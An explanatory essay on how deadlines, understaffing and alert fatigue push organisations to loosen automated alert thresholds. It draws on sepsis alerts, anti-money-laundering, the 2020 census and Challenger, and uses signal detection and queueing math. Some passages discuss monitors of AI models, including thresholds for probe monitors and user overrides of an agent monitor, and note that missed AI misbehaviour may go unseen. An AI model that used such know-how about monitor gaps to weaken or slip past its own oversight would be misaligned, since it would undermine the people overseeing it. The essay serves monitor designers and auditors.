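# Operational Pressure and the Loosening of Automated Alert Thresholds

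## What an alert threshold does and how it can be weakened

An alert threshold is the score or rule at which an automated monitor raises an alert to flag a case for attention. Hospitals use such monitors to spot patients who are getting worse, banks to spot money laundering, census offices to spot interviewers who make up answers, and AI companies to spot dangerous conversations or actions by their models. In each setting, a person or another program then has to review the case and decide what to do.

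That work takes time and money. An organisation that runs short of either can add staff or make the monitor less demanding. The question is whether deadlines, heavy workloads and understaffing predictably push organisations to weaken the monitor by loosening the threshold, overriding alerts, or clearing them without checking. This matters because a weakened monitor looks much like a sound one from outside. The software still runs and alerts still arrive, so a regulator who asks whether monitoring is in place can truthfully be told that it is, even though more of the harmful cases go unnoticed.

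### From score to alert

Most monitors work in two steps. The software estimates the probability that a case is a target, then issues a prompt if the estimate exceeds the threshold (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021, *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*). For example, many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its second version gives every patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). When the score passes the threshold that the health system has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

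The numerical value of an alert threshold means little without local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. An outsider who knows only that a hospital has raised its threshold from 20 to 30 therefore cannot tell how many more sepsis cases the alert will miss.

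Wherever its threshold is set, a monitor will make two kinds of error: false alarms, which are alerts on harmless cases, and misses, which are harmful cases that raise no alert. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe distinguish two properties that govern these errors: how well the system tells harmful cases from harmless ones, and where its threshold is set. Better software or data can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

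Their own experiments, with student pilots and a simulated warning of approaching aircraft, show the exchange in small numbers. In each condition with a simple on-off alert, the monitor judged 60 of 80 aircraft correctly and 20 wrongly. At a neutral threshold the 20 errors were 10 misses and 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold they were 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Designers usually prefer the lower setting, Wickens and Colcombe note, because they assume that a miss costs more than a false alarm. (Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, has a formula for the best setting once somebody has put a value on each error.)

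AI safety monitors, which score the conversations or actions of an AI system, face the same trade-off. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that reads a language model's internal states as the model writes its answer. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor caught about 90% of harmful answers within the first 16 monitored tokens (word fragments) when its threshold let it trigger on 10% of safe answers. With a threshold that halved these false triggers, it caught about 77%. Both figures come from the data the developers used to set the thresholds.

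### A worked example

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 cases a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate (the share of cases that are harmful) is 1 in 10,000. At its current threshold, the monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. That gives 9 true alerts a day (0.90 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,990). The organisation then raises the threshold, and the monitor now catches 60% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

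| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| All alerts | about 1,009 | about 106 |
| Misses | 1 | 4 |
| Precision (share of alerts that are justified) | 0.9% | 5.7% |

Raising the threshold cuts the workload by roughly nine tenths and increases misses from 1 to 4. If each alert takes ten minutes to examine, the lower threshold requires 21 people on eight-hour shifts and the higher one little more than two. The change removes about 903 alerts, 3 of them justified, so the organisation saves about 50 hours of work for each additional harmful case it misses. That may be a sensible trade-off for a minor billing error but probably not for a terrorist payment.

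The gains from raising the threshold are easier to see than the losses. The day after the change, the queue is short and precision is six times higher, so the monitor has improved by the usual measures. The three additional misses do not appear in the alert records, because a miss is a harmful case that raised no alert. An organisation can find them through below-threshold testing, which means checking a sample of cases that raised no alert. Only 4 of the 99,894 cases without an alert at the higher threshold are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them. It is better to sample cases between the old and new thresholds, where about 1 in 300 is harmful.

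A monitor that looks for rare events normally has low precision. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a computer installation with 100,000 events a day and at most two real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be genuine, that detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%. Catching a larger share of intrusions would barely improve precision, because harmless events outnumber them so heavily. Axelsson expected that an officer who received so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

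The trade-off can be worse in real monitors than in the invented example. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* includes figures for NEWS2, a points score that hospital staff calculate from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Raising the alarm threshold from 5 to 7 cut the number of alarms by 70%, from 7,382 to 2,209, but it also cut the share of sepsis cases caught from 42% to 20%. Precision rose only from 14.5% to 22.6%. The worse a monitor is at distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones, the more harmful cases it misses when its threshold is raised to reduce false alarms.

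### Ways to weaken a monitor

Loosening is any change that makes a monitor raise fewer alerts or makes its alerts matter less, whatever the reason. Tuning is a change, including a tightening, that is justified by evidence about what the monitor will miss and what the organisation will save. Erosion is loosening done to relieve pressure, without evidence that the added misses are acceptable. The same adjustment can be tuning or erosion, depending only on the evidence for it.

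Raising the threshold is the most obvious way to loosen it. There are at least six others, and all seven leave the monitor switched on. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | A bank flags cash deposits above $9,000 instead of $5,000. |
| Cap the number of alerts | Reviewers receive the 200 highest-scoring alerts each day, and the system drops the rest. |
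| Lengthen the time before escalation | An unanswered alert reaches a manager after 48 hours instead of 24. |
| Suppress an alarm | A plant operator mutes a pressure alarm until the end of the shift. |
| Cut follow-up checks | A second reviewer rechecks one closed alert in 50 instead of one in 10. |
| Clear alerts unexamined | A reviewer selects 300 old alerts and marks them all "no concern". |
| Override a block | A doctor types "benefit outweighs risk" and prescribes a drug that the software has blocked. |

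A threshold can be set so high that a running monitor catches very little. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that the developers of a hospital warning system had left its threshold at 0.72, a fixed value that nobody had derived from data. Only 621 of 160,748 scored periods of patient time crossed it, and the system caught 4.3% of the periods that preceded a deterioration. A threshold of 0.153, derived from the scores, caught 35.2%. The cause was an old constant in the code rather than operational pressure, but an organisation that wanted fewer alerts could deliberately set a threshold with the same effect.

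If reviewers take the highest scores first, a cap on alerts acts as a threshold that rises on busy days and falls on quiet ones, so the monitor is weakest when there is most to find. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), described a bank that had set such limits based on staff size rather than transaction risk. A cap does not always weaken monitoring, though. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that an intensive care unit agree on an alert budget with its clinical team before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 possible alerts. If the team will accept two alerts a day, the alert rate must stay at or below 1.7%. Unlike a bank that caps alerts to fit its headcount, the team also sets a minimum precision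 of one useful alert in three, and a model too weak to meet both conditions does not go into use.

Suppressing alarms can be legitimate in industry. According to Instrumentation.co.za, two standards for alarm systems, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, recognise three forms of suppression. Suppression by design applies when the state of the plant makes an alarm irrelevant. An alarm can also be taken out of service, for instance during maintenance. In the third form, shelving, an operator silences an alarm for a time and engineering controls bring it back. The OPC Foundation's *3.1.18 Shelving* defines shelving as something done because an alarm is a nuisance to the operator.

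Muting alerts even temporarily can do more harm than it seems to. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for several hours. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially, but precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues modelled a silence of the same length and found that the scores became worse at ranking patients who were about to develop sepsis above those who were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, performance fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the silence then covers the hours when a useful alert would have come.

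Some changes leave every alert in place but weaken what happens afterwards. The 2020 United States census offers three examples. Its software alerted supervisors when an interviewer's behaviour suggested poor work or invented data, and sent a manager a "stale" alert if the supervisor had not dealt with the first one in time. *2020 Census Alert* (Zabarsky, 2020), a memorandum from the inspector general's office that oversees the Census Bureau, reports that in February 2020 the Bureau lengthened that time from two days to three to ease the burden on managers. A second memorandum in the series, which Zabarsky sent in December 2020, reports that the Bureau reduced follow-up checks for about a month by cutting from six to three the number of days on which staff would try to reach a household for a repeat interview. It also describes training guides that encouraged clerks who could not tell whether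 an interview was sound to pass it and "move on".

Unlike all of these, an override is a decision someone makes about one particular case. Some systems openly allow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the actions of a long-running AI model, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Without an override, every false alarm would end the session. How much protection remains depends on how carefully the user checks before letting the model continue.

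The list of seven is also incomplete. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, names several more settings that determine the number of alarms, including how long a reading must stay abnormal, how long the system waits before sounding an alarm, and how it filters out faulty signals. An auditor who checks only the threshold could miss changes to these settings that greatly reduce the number of alarms.

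### Pressure and nuisance

Operational pressure is anything, such as a deadline, that makes it harder for an organisation to handle alerts. In August 2020 the Census Bureau announced that fieldwork would end on September 30 instead of October 31, and it cut the number of days for repeat interviews to help meet the new schedule.

An output target can do the same without a fixed end date. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2020) reported that census interviewers could earn awards of up to $1,400 based on hours worked and cases completed per hour, regardless of accuracy. The Census Bureau's alert software flagged interviewers who finished interviews too quickly or completed far more cases than others nearby, so the Bureau was rewarding speed that could also trigger an alert.

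The third kind is a staff shortage, which often comes from a decision to save money. At the bank in the New York case, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls wrote in 2009 that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin".

Nuisance is annoyance at false alarms, and unlike operational pressure, it needs no deadline, target or shortage. Someone may take the battery out of a smoke alarm because toast sets it off, even when they are in no hurry. According to *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, plant engineers class alarms that are irrelevant to the operator as nuisance or "bad actor" alarms. On hospital wards, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Frequent false alarms wore staff out, and they began to ignore alarms and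 in some cases deliberately disabled them. Researchers call this declining response alert fatigue.

The two causes have different signs and remedies. If pressure is the cause, loosening should follow a new deadline or a cut in staff, and should ease when the deadline passes or help arrives. If nuisance is the cause, people will keep ignoring alerts, even on quiet days, until the monitor becomes more accurate. In practice the two often mix, since a false alarm is more irritating to somebody who has no time for it. But the worked example shows that either can occur without the other. With 25 reviewers, the organisation could examine all 1,009 alerts a day, and its staff might still stop taking them seriously because 99 in 100 are false. With five reviewers, it could examine only 240, however much the staff trusted the monitor. Evidence that people ignore bad alarms is therefore not enough to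 show that pressure loosens thresholds.

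## When loosening a threshold is justified

An organisation that is short of reviewers may be right to raise its alert threshold, depending on how much harm the added misses cause compared with the work saved. Signal detection theory uses that comparison to derive a rule for setting the threshold, and the rule also shows how operational pressure can change which threshold is best.

### The rule for the best threshold

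Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the rule in its standard form. A monitor should raise an alert when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence points to harm. If 3% of harmful cases get a certain score but only 0.1% of harmless ones do, that score has a likelihood ratio of 30. The base rate is p, so (1 − p) / p is the number of harmless cases for every harmful one. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off people are than if the harmless case had been left alone. The cost of a miss is how much worse the outcome is than if the harmful case had been caught, so it is small when a hospital has no treatment to offer, however ill the patient is.

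The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. The odds that a case is harmful equal its likelihood ratio times the prior odds, p / (1 − p). An alert is worth raising when those odds, multiplied by the loss from a miss, exceed the loss from a false alarm.

In the earlier worked example, there are 9,999 harmless cases for every harmful one. Raising the threshold removes the alerts on 30% of the harmful cases and 0.9% of the harmless ones, so the removed alerts have an average likelihood ratio of about 33. Dividing 9,999 by 33 shows that these alerts are worth keeping only if a miss costs more than about 300 false alarms. Counting gives the same answer, since the higher threshold saves about 900 reviews and adds 3 misses. At ten minutes a review and $40 an hour, 300 reviews cost $2,000. The organisation should therefore choose the higher threshold if a miss costs $500, and the lower one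 if a miss costs $20,000. If a miss costs close to $2,000, a threshold between the two will probably be better than either, because the higher-scoring alerts in the gap are more often justified than the lower-scoring ones.

Whether raising the threshold is justified also depends on the base rate. If 1 case in 1,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, raising it would still avoid about 900 reviews but would add 30 misses, so it would be justified only if avoiding 30 reviews mattered more than catching one harmful case.

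When a monitor's score is an accurate probability, the rule simplifies to raising an alert whenever that probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. Anyone who sets a threshold is therefore judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if they never calculate it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 of every 100 women without cancer. The 5% threshold is best if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold is best if it is 49 times as bad.

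Developers of AI safety monitors can easily leave unstated how many reviews they think preventing a miss is worth. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read the internal states of AI agents, describes two ways to choose a threshold. A developer can assign values to detections and false alarms and maximise the difference, or can set a false-alarm budget and catch as much as possible within it. The paper takes the second approach and does not measure how much harm a mistaken review or block does. But a false-alarm budget still implies a judgement about how many reviews a miss is worth. In the worked example, a budget of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless cases leads to the higher threshold, which is better than the lower one only if preventing a miss is worth fewer than 300 reviews.

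A badly placed threshold can waste good equipment. In an industrial inspection example in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), the expected cost was €1.4 million with the best threshold and €1.9 million, or 34% more, with another threshold for the same inspection signal.

The rule treats the alert as the final decision, but a person usually makes that decision. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm so sensitive that people learn to ignore it, which leaves them in more danger than a less sensitive one would. In their experiment, 47 people corrected text with a simulated spell checker, and the better setting depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For more able users on easier passages, the more sensitive setting cut errors by 30%. Since the effect on people can favour either a higher or a lower threshold,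 an organisation has to measure it. In the worked example, if the extra false alarms led reviewers to clear more than 3 of the 9 true alerts by mistake, the organisation would stop more harm with the higher threshold, provided that reviewers handled the shorter queue well.

### The price of reviewer time

So far each review has cost ten minutes of wages. When reviewers are scarce, each review also takes time they could have spent on other work.

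Suppose the organisation has only five reviewers, who can examine 240 alerts a day. The lower threshold produces 1,009 alerts, which include 9 harmful cases. If the reviewers pick 240 alerts at random, they will find about 2 of those cases. At the higher threshold they can examine all 106 alerts and find 6. Raising the threshold nearly triples the number of harmful cases they catch, so operational pressure justifies loosening here. Sorting the queue by score would work better still, because reviewers would examine the same 106 alerts first and then have time for the next 134.

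Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, put a price on the time. They model a team that checks drafts written by AI, but the same reasoning applies to other queues for scarce reviewers. In the model, it pays to check a draft only if the probability that it contains an error exceeds:

θ / (κ × K)

Here θ (theta) is the loss that each unit of extra reviewer time causes by delaying everything else in the queue, K is the loss if an error gets through, and κ (kappa) is the rate at which checking removes errors. If θ doubles and nothing else changes, the threshold also doubles, and the best amount of checking falls for drafts that still exceed it.

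In the model, the average wait depends partly on u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time reviewers are busy. This figure is 1 when they are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A modest increase in work can therefore greatly increase the delay caused by each extra minute of checking.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, drafts arrive at a constant rate, but more of them are risky. Risky drafts need more attention, so the queue grows, the value of reviewers' time roughly triples, and the best threshold for checking a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers then pass a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it, even though errors have become more common. This result is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo have not fitted the model to a real workplace. Still, it shows that reviewers can check less under pressure without being lazy or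 careless.

An organisation should not set its threshold only by how many alerts its staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 100 people might need a service. One in ten asks for it unprompted, and six in ten ask if an alert prompts them. If more people ask than the service can help, it chooses among them at random. With 40 places, it should flag the 60 people with the highest scores, and with 10 places only the top 30. A manager who matched requests to the 10 places would flag nobody, because ten people would ask anyway. On the example's assumptions, the service would then help about five people who needed it, instead of the seven it would help by flagging the top 30. In the paper's simulation, based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit available from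 the best one.

The scarcity of reviewer time also depends on the organisation's own choices. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, modelled an intensive care unit with only three free beds. The shortage reduced the benefit of a model that selected patients for admission, but converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of it. An organisation short of reviewers can likewise hire more. In the worked example, returning to the lower threshold would take about 19 more reviewers and catch 3 more harmful cases a day, which is roughly six days of a reviewer's work per case. If catching a harmful case is worth more than that much work, the organisation should loosen the threshold only until it can add staff.

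A shortage of capacity can keep a threshold too high for years, even when the reason for it and the target are public. England's bowel cancer screening programme refers people for further tests when a stool sample contains more than a set amount of blood. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and the programme is now lowering the threshold from 120 micrograms per gram to 80. It aims to finish the change by March 2028. Hospital Healthcare's *FIT threshold triggering bowel cancer investigation to be lowered* gives official estimates of 35% more screening colonoscopies a year and about 600 more cancers found early. Cancer Research UK reports that the committee considers 20 the best threshold but advises approaching it gradually because of the demand on colonoscopy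 and pathology services.

### Whose costs count

The rule gives the right threshold only if it counts everyone's losses. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's gains and losses are the same as the whole system's. In practice, reviewers and their managers lose time and fall short of targets because of alerts, while missed detections often harm patients, customers or the public.

Suppose that each miss in the worked example does harm equal to the cost of 1,000 reviews, but the organisation bears only a tenth of it. The organisation should keep the lower threshold if it counts all the harm, because 1,000 is more than 300, but choose the higher one if it counts only its own share of 100. Its managers could therefore do the calculation correctly and still pick a threshold that does more harm than good. Bartolucci and Vivo point out a similar problem with measuring time. If errors end up with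 customers, other teams, auditors or a later reporting period, the team's own figures omit the work of correcting them, and a process that lets errors through seems to take less time than it does.

A firm can also be biased towards setting its threshold too low if it fears fines for misses but does not bear the harm from false alarms. A false alarm may freeze an innocent customer's account or send a healthy patient for a biopsy. No measurement can settle how many frozen accounts are as bad as one undetected crime, because that is a value judgement. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that signal detection theory can help show how far such judgements should move a threshold, but only when combined with the base rate.

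### A test for tuning and erosion

Outsiders rarely know all these costs, so they cannot easily check whether a new threshold is right. They can ask how the organisation arrived at it. Four questions help to tell tuning from erosion:

1. Did anyone measure the misses that the change would add?
2. Did someone with no stake in output make the decision?
3. Did the organisation record the change and its reasons?
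4. If pressure prompted the change, will it lapse when the pressure ends?

Measuring misses matters most, and an organisation can do it by testing cases below the threshold or by applying the new threshold to old cases with known outcomes. It also matters how far the result can be trusted and how long it will stay valid. A production manager has a reason to underestimate the harm from a miss. Without a record of each change, nobody can compare the forecast with what happened, and several small increases can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved. When a busy period ends, reviewers have more time and the best threshold falls, so a shortage of reviewer time cannot justify keeping the threshold high afterwards.

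Good records do not make a decision right. An organisation can pass on all four questions and still be wrong, perhaps because its old cases come from a year with a lower base rate, or because it gave too little weight to missed cases. In the example with five reviewers and an unsorted queue, a supervisor who raised the threshold on a hunch and told nobody would have failed on all four questions but caught nearly three times as many harmful cases.

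This objection is correct. The test shows whether an organisation had good reason to think a change was acceptable, not whether the change did harm. It is still useful because it identifies changes whose harm, if any, would probably go unnoticed. The test also allows a quick response to an emergency, since an organisation with no time to measure anything can loosen a threshold for a fixed period and check a sample of the cases below it in the meantime.

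### Seasonal thresholds in China

Hand, foot and mouth disease is a common viral infection of young children. China's automated alert system flags unusual rises in cases so that local health staff can respond. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* reports that the system produced 106,005 signals in the two years from May 2010, with a sensitivity of 92.7%.

*Adjusting outbreak detection algorithms for surveillance during epidemic and non-epidemic periods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2011) tested thresholds that change with the season, using data from Shandong province. For each of three detection methods, the best threshold differed between the epidemic season and the rest of the year. With seasonal thresholds, the methods kept the same sensitivity and detected outbreaks just as quickly, while the rate of false alerts outside the epidemic season fell by nearly half.

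Li and colleagues' study is a good example of tuning. They measured both misses and delay and published the results. Their thresholds vary with the disease rather than the workload, so the looser setting ends when the epidemic season begins. The study used past data, and a health agency would still have to adopt the thresholds, so it does not settle who should make that decision. A change that adds no misses and no delay is worthwhile however harmful a miss would be.

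The check on delay was important because a higher threshold generally slows detection, as *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* notes. That study, of Ross River virus, also found that stricter settings made slow-growing outbreaks harder to detect. Equal sensitivity on one province's past outbreaks therefore does not guarantee equal sensitivity to an outbreak that grows differently.

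Evidence can also favour a lower threshold. *How to select a proper early warning threshold* compared thresholds for six diseases in one district of Shanghai with the national recommendation. The best local threshold was lower than the national one for four of the diseases, including hand, foot and mouth disease, and the same for the other two. An organisation that looks for evidence only when it wants fewer alerts will miss cases where the threshold should be lowered.

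### Blood pressure alerts in Rotterdam

van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, studied 174 patients of a Rotterdam hospital who measured their blood pressure at home. Over a year, nurses dealt with 3,646 alerts by hand. More than half of these came from a single reading above or below a set limit.

The researchers calculated that raising the upper alert thresholds from 170 to 180 for systolic pressure (the upper number) and from 105 to 110 for diastolic pressure (the lower one) would have removed about half of the alerts for high readings. They estimated this would have saved 5,973 minutes of nurses' time, or a little under two hours a week.

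Van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed that an alert had no clinical effect if the nurse took only administrative action. That may be reasonable, but it does not cover all the alerts that the change would remove. Their figures imply that about 240 of the 952 removed alerts had led to a clinical action, meaning that a nurse phoned or messaged the patient. The number of alerts leading to clinical action would therefore fall from 550 to about 310, a loss of over 40%. They nevertheless describe the change as relatively safe, because the share of alerts that needed such action would rise by only three or four percentage points.

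Some of those patients would have heard from a nurse anyway, because another alert went off on the same day. Across the whole programme, fewer than a third of clinical actions included a change of treatment. If the same share applied to the removed alerts, the hospital would save about 80 minutes of nurses' time for each treatment change it lost or delayed. The researchers did not collect clinical data, so we can't tell from patients' outcomes whether that is a good exchange. They report no emergency admissions or major heart problems since the programme began, but the programme was using the old thresholds.

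The study documents its method well and recommends weighing clinical risks before any change and monitoring patients afterwards. But nobody measured the harm from the added misses, and the authors' affiliations include the hospital department that runs the programme and the company that supplies the software. The proposal also does not specify when the old thresholds would return. If the hospital raised its thresholds to save nurses' time on this evidence alone, that would be erosion, even though it was well documented. The hospital could get better evidence by having a doctor read its records for those 240 or so alerts and count the patients whose treatment would have come too late.

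## The argument that pressure loosens thresholds

If the Rotterdam hospital raised its blood pressure thresholds, its nurses would gain nearly two hours a week straight away. Any harm to patients would come later, and perhaps nobody would connect it with the change. The argument that operational pressure loosens thresholds generalises from this imbalance. It has four premises:

1. The people who handle alerts, or their managers, can loosen the monitor.
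2. Operational pressure makes each alert more costly to them.
3. Misses are rare, come to light late and are hard to see.
4. Each loosening therefore looks like a success, which invites the next.

An organisation that controls its own monitor has reason enough to loosen it when each alert becomes more of a burden to handle. Raising the threshold can be the right choice when reviewers are scarce. But if the organisation cannot see which problems the monitor misses, it can raise the threshold too far without knowing, even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

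### Who can loosen a monitor

Many organisations do not let reviewers change the threshold themselves. A change may need approval from a clinical committee, an engineer or a regulator, and pressure on the reviewers would then seem unable to affect the monitor.

A reviewer who cannot raise the threshold can still clear alerts without reading them, and no approval procedure can make a tired person pay attention. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) observes that people practically never follow work rules to the letter. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and their violations look quite rational given their workload and the time they have. Some organisations let users set the threshold themselves. Gadala and colleagues note that vendors sell some alerting tools with adjustable thresholds but no guidance on choosing one, which lets an organisation shift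 responsibility for certain failures to its users.

Formal approval also protects less than it seems to if the approvers work under the same pressure. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had found damage to these seals for years and kept flying. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her long study of the case, Vaughan (1997) found that managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions, and that the engineers who opposed the last launch had recommended the earlier ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident interpreted NASA's formal waivers as reckless disregard for requirements, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, whereas Vaughan concluded that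 the waivers followed the agency's own procedure. An approval step is therefore a real obstacle to loosening only if the approver has no stake in the schedule and asks for evidence about misses.

### What an alert costs under pressure

In the queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo, each extra minute of checking causes far more delay when reviewers are already busy. That supports the second premise, but pressure can also make a miss more harmful. On a ward that is short of nurses, staff look in on patients less often, so an alert may be the only warning they get. They might value alerts more than they would on a quiet day.

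Which effect is stronger depends largely on who suffers from a miss. A nurse who clears an alert may be at the bedside when the patient collapses, so she has reason to take the next alert seriously however busy she is. The premise is more convincing for a bank employee who clears a money-laundering alert, because that employee will probably never meet anyone the laundering harmed.

An organisation may also respond to pressure by adding checks. Rasmussen describes field research by a Berkeley group, which found that aircraft carrier crews reorganised when the tempo of operations rose, with a great deal of overlap between functions that protected them against errors. Overlap requires enough people, though, and a carrier at high tempo is not necessarily understaffed. Pressure should loosen a monitor's thresholds mainly where the organisation cannot or will not add staff to relieve that pressure.

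Pressure can have an effect without anyone giving an order. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, were worried about the cold and arranged a teleconference with NASA. According to Vaughan, they set their own deadline. They wanted a decision before fuelling began at half past midnight, because draining the tank after a cancelled launch was slow and expensive. They divided up the charts for their case and did not look them over together. The charts were full of inconsistencies, which made the case against launching easier to reject.

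### Why precision rises as protection falls

In the worked example of 100,000 cases a day, raising the threshold cuts the number of harmful cases caught by a third, from 9 to 6, but cuts the total number of alerts by about nine tenths. Precision, the share of alerts that are justified, therefore rises from 0.9% to 5.7%.

Every increase in the threshold raises precision, as long as higher scores are more often justified than lower ones. Precision would rise by the same amount whether a miss cost $500, making the higher threshold the right choice, or $20,000, making it a bad mistake. We therefore cannot use precision to judge whether a change was wise. A monitor that raised only two alerts a day, one of them true, would have a precision of 50% and would miss nine out of ten harmful cases.

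A careful manager might still notice that the team now catches 6 cases a day instead of 9. However, catches would also fall to 6 if the threshold had stayed the same and the number of harmful cases had dropped from 10 to between 6 and 7. No one can tell from the alert records whether the monitor is missing more harmful cases or fewer are occurring, and the manager who approved the change has a reason to prefer the second explanation.

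Random variation also hides the drop at first. If harmful cases arrive at random, a monitor that catches 9 a day on average will catch 6 or fewer on about one day in five. After a month at an average of 6 a day, the drop would be obvious, with about 180 catches instead of 270. But many monitors look for much rarer events. If a monitor usually caught 9 cases a year, a single year with 6 would be almost no evidence of a drop.

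Some misses are obvious to everyone. If a collision warning fails to sound and two aircraft collide, investigators will examine the warning system within days. In the monitoring of money laundering or of conversations with AI models, a miss may never be discovered. The third premise therefore applies only to some monitors, which leads to the prediction that organisations will loosen monitors less readily where misses surface quickly and people can trace them to the monitor.

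The misses that lead up to an accident may go unnoticed even when the accident itself is conspicuous. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, and Rasmussen points out that breaching one of them has "no immediate, visible effect" while the others hold. NASA's engineers thought damage to the first O-ring was tolerable because a second would back it up. Similarly, a reviewer on an alert team may work quickly, believing that a colleague rechecks one closed alert in ten, when somebody in another department has cut the rechecks to one in fifty. Each change saves a little work and would be fairly safe without the other.

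Rasmussen writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An organisation that measures its queue and its precision can manage both, but to manage misses it has to measure them separately, for example with below-threshold testing.

### From one loosening to the next

One successful loosening does not obviously lead to another. In the worked example, the higher threshold removed about 903 alerts a day, and the next increase could remove at most the remaining 106. A team with a short queue has little to gain from raising the threshold again, so the first three premises might explain why a team raises it once and then stops.

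Further loosening may depend on what the organisation does with its spare reviewers. If it gives other work to the 19 or so it no longer needs, the remaining staff can handle only the higher threshold, and the next shortage, perhaps when one of them leaves, starts from that threshold. Returning to the lower threshold would mean finding 19 people to catch 3 more cases a day, which is much harder to justify to a finance department than keeping them would have been. Further loosening should be less likely if the organisation holds the spare reviewers in reserve until it has measured how many cases the higher threshold misses.

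Precedent can have a similar effect without any change in staffing. In Vaughan's account, NASA's critical decision was the first one, when engineers who had expected no damage to the O-rings found some and judged it acceptable. "You can't go back," one manager told her. NASA based later risk assessments on that judgement and gradually accepted more damage.

People also take a clean record as proof of safety. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a worker who cuts wood without setting up a safety device, because it is quicker and he has done it many times without an accident. His record is weaker evidence than he thinks, because even if the shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, he has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 uses unharmed.

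A serious accident can reverse this loosening. Vaughan writes that both NASA and the US Forest Service learned most after people had died. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it describes slow loosening between accidents and abrupt tightening after each one, rather than continuous loosening. But tightening may not remove the cause. After Challenger, the commission's remedies were mainly to fix the technology, replace the managers responsible and tighten the rules for decisions, and Vaughan thought many of the organisational problems remained.

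### Rasmussen, Vaughan and Hollnagel

Three theories of safety support parts of this argument, but they describe different processes.

Rasmussen pictures an organisation moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly make small changes to how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. These changes would have no overall direction on their own, but managers push away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures make the organisation likely to drift towards the boundary of safe work. A review team might try several ways of handling its queue and keep the faster ones, without ever deciding to be less careful.

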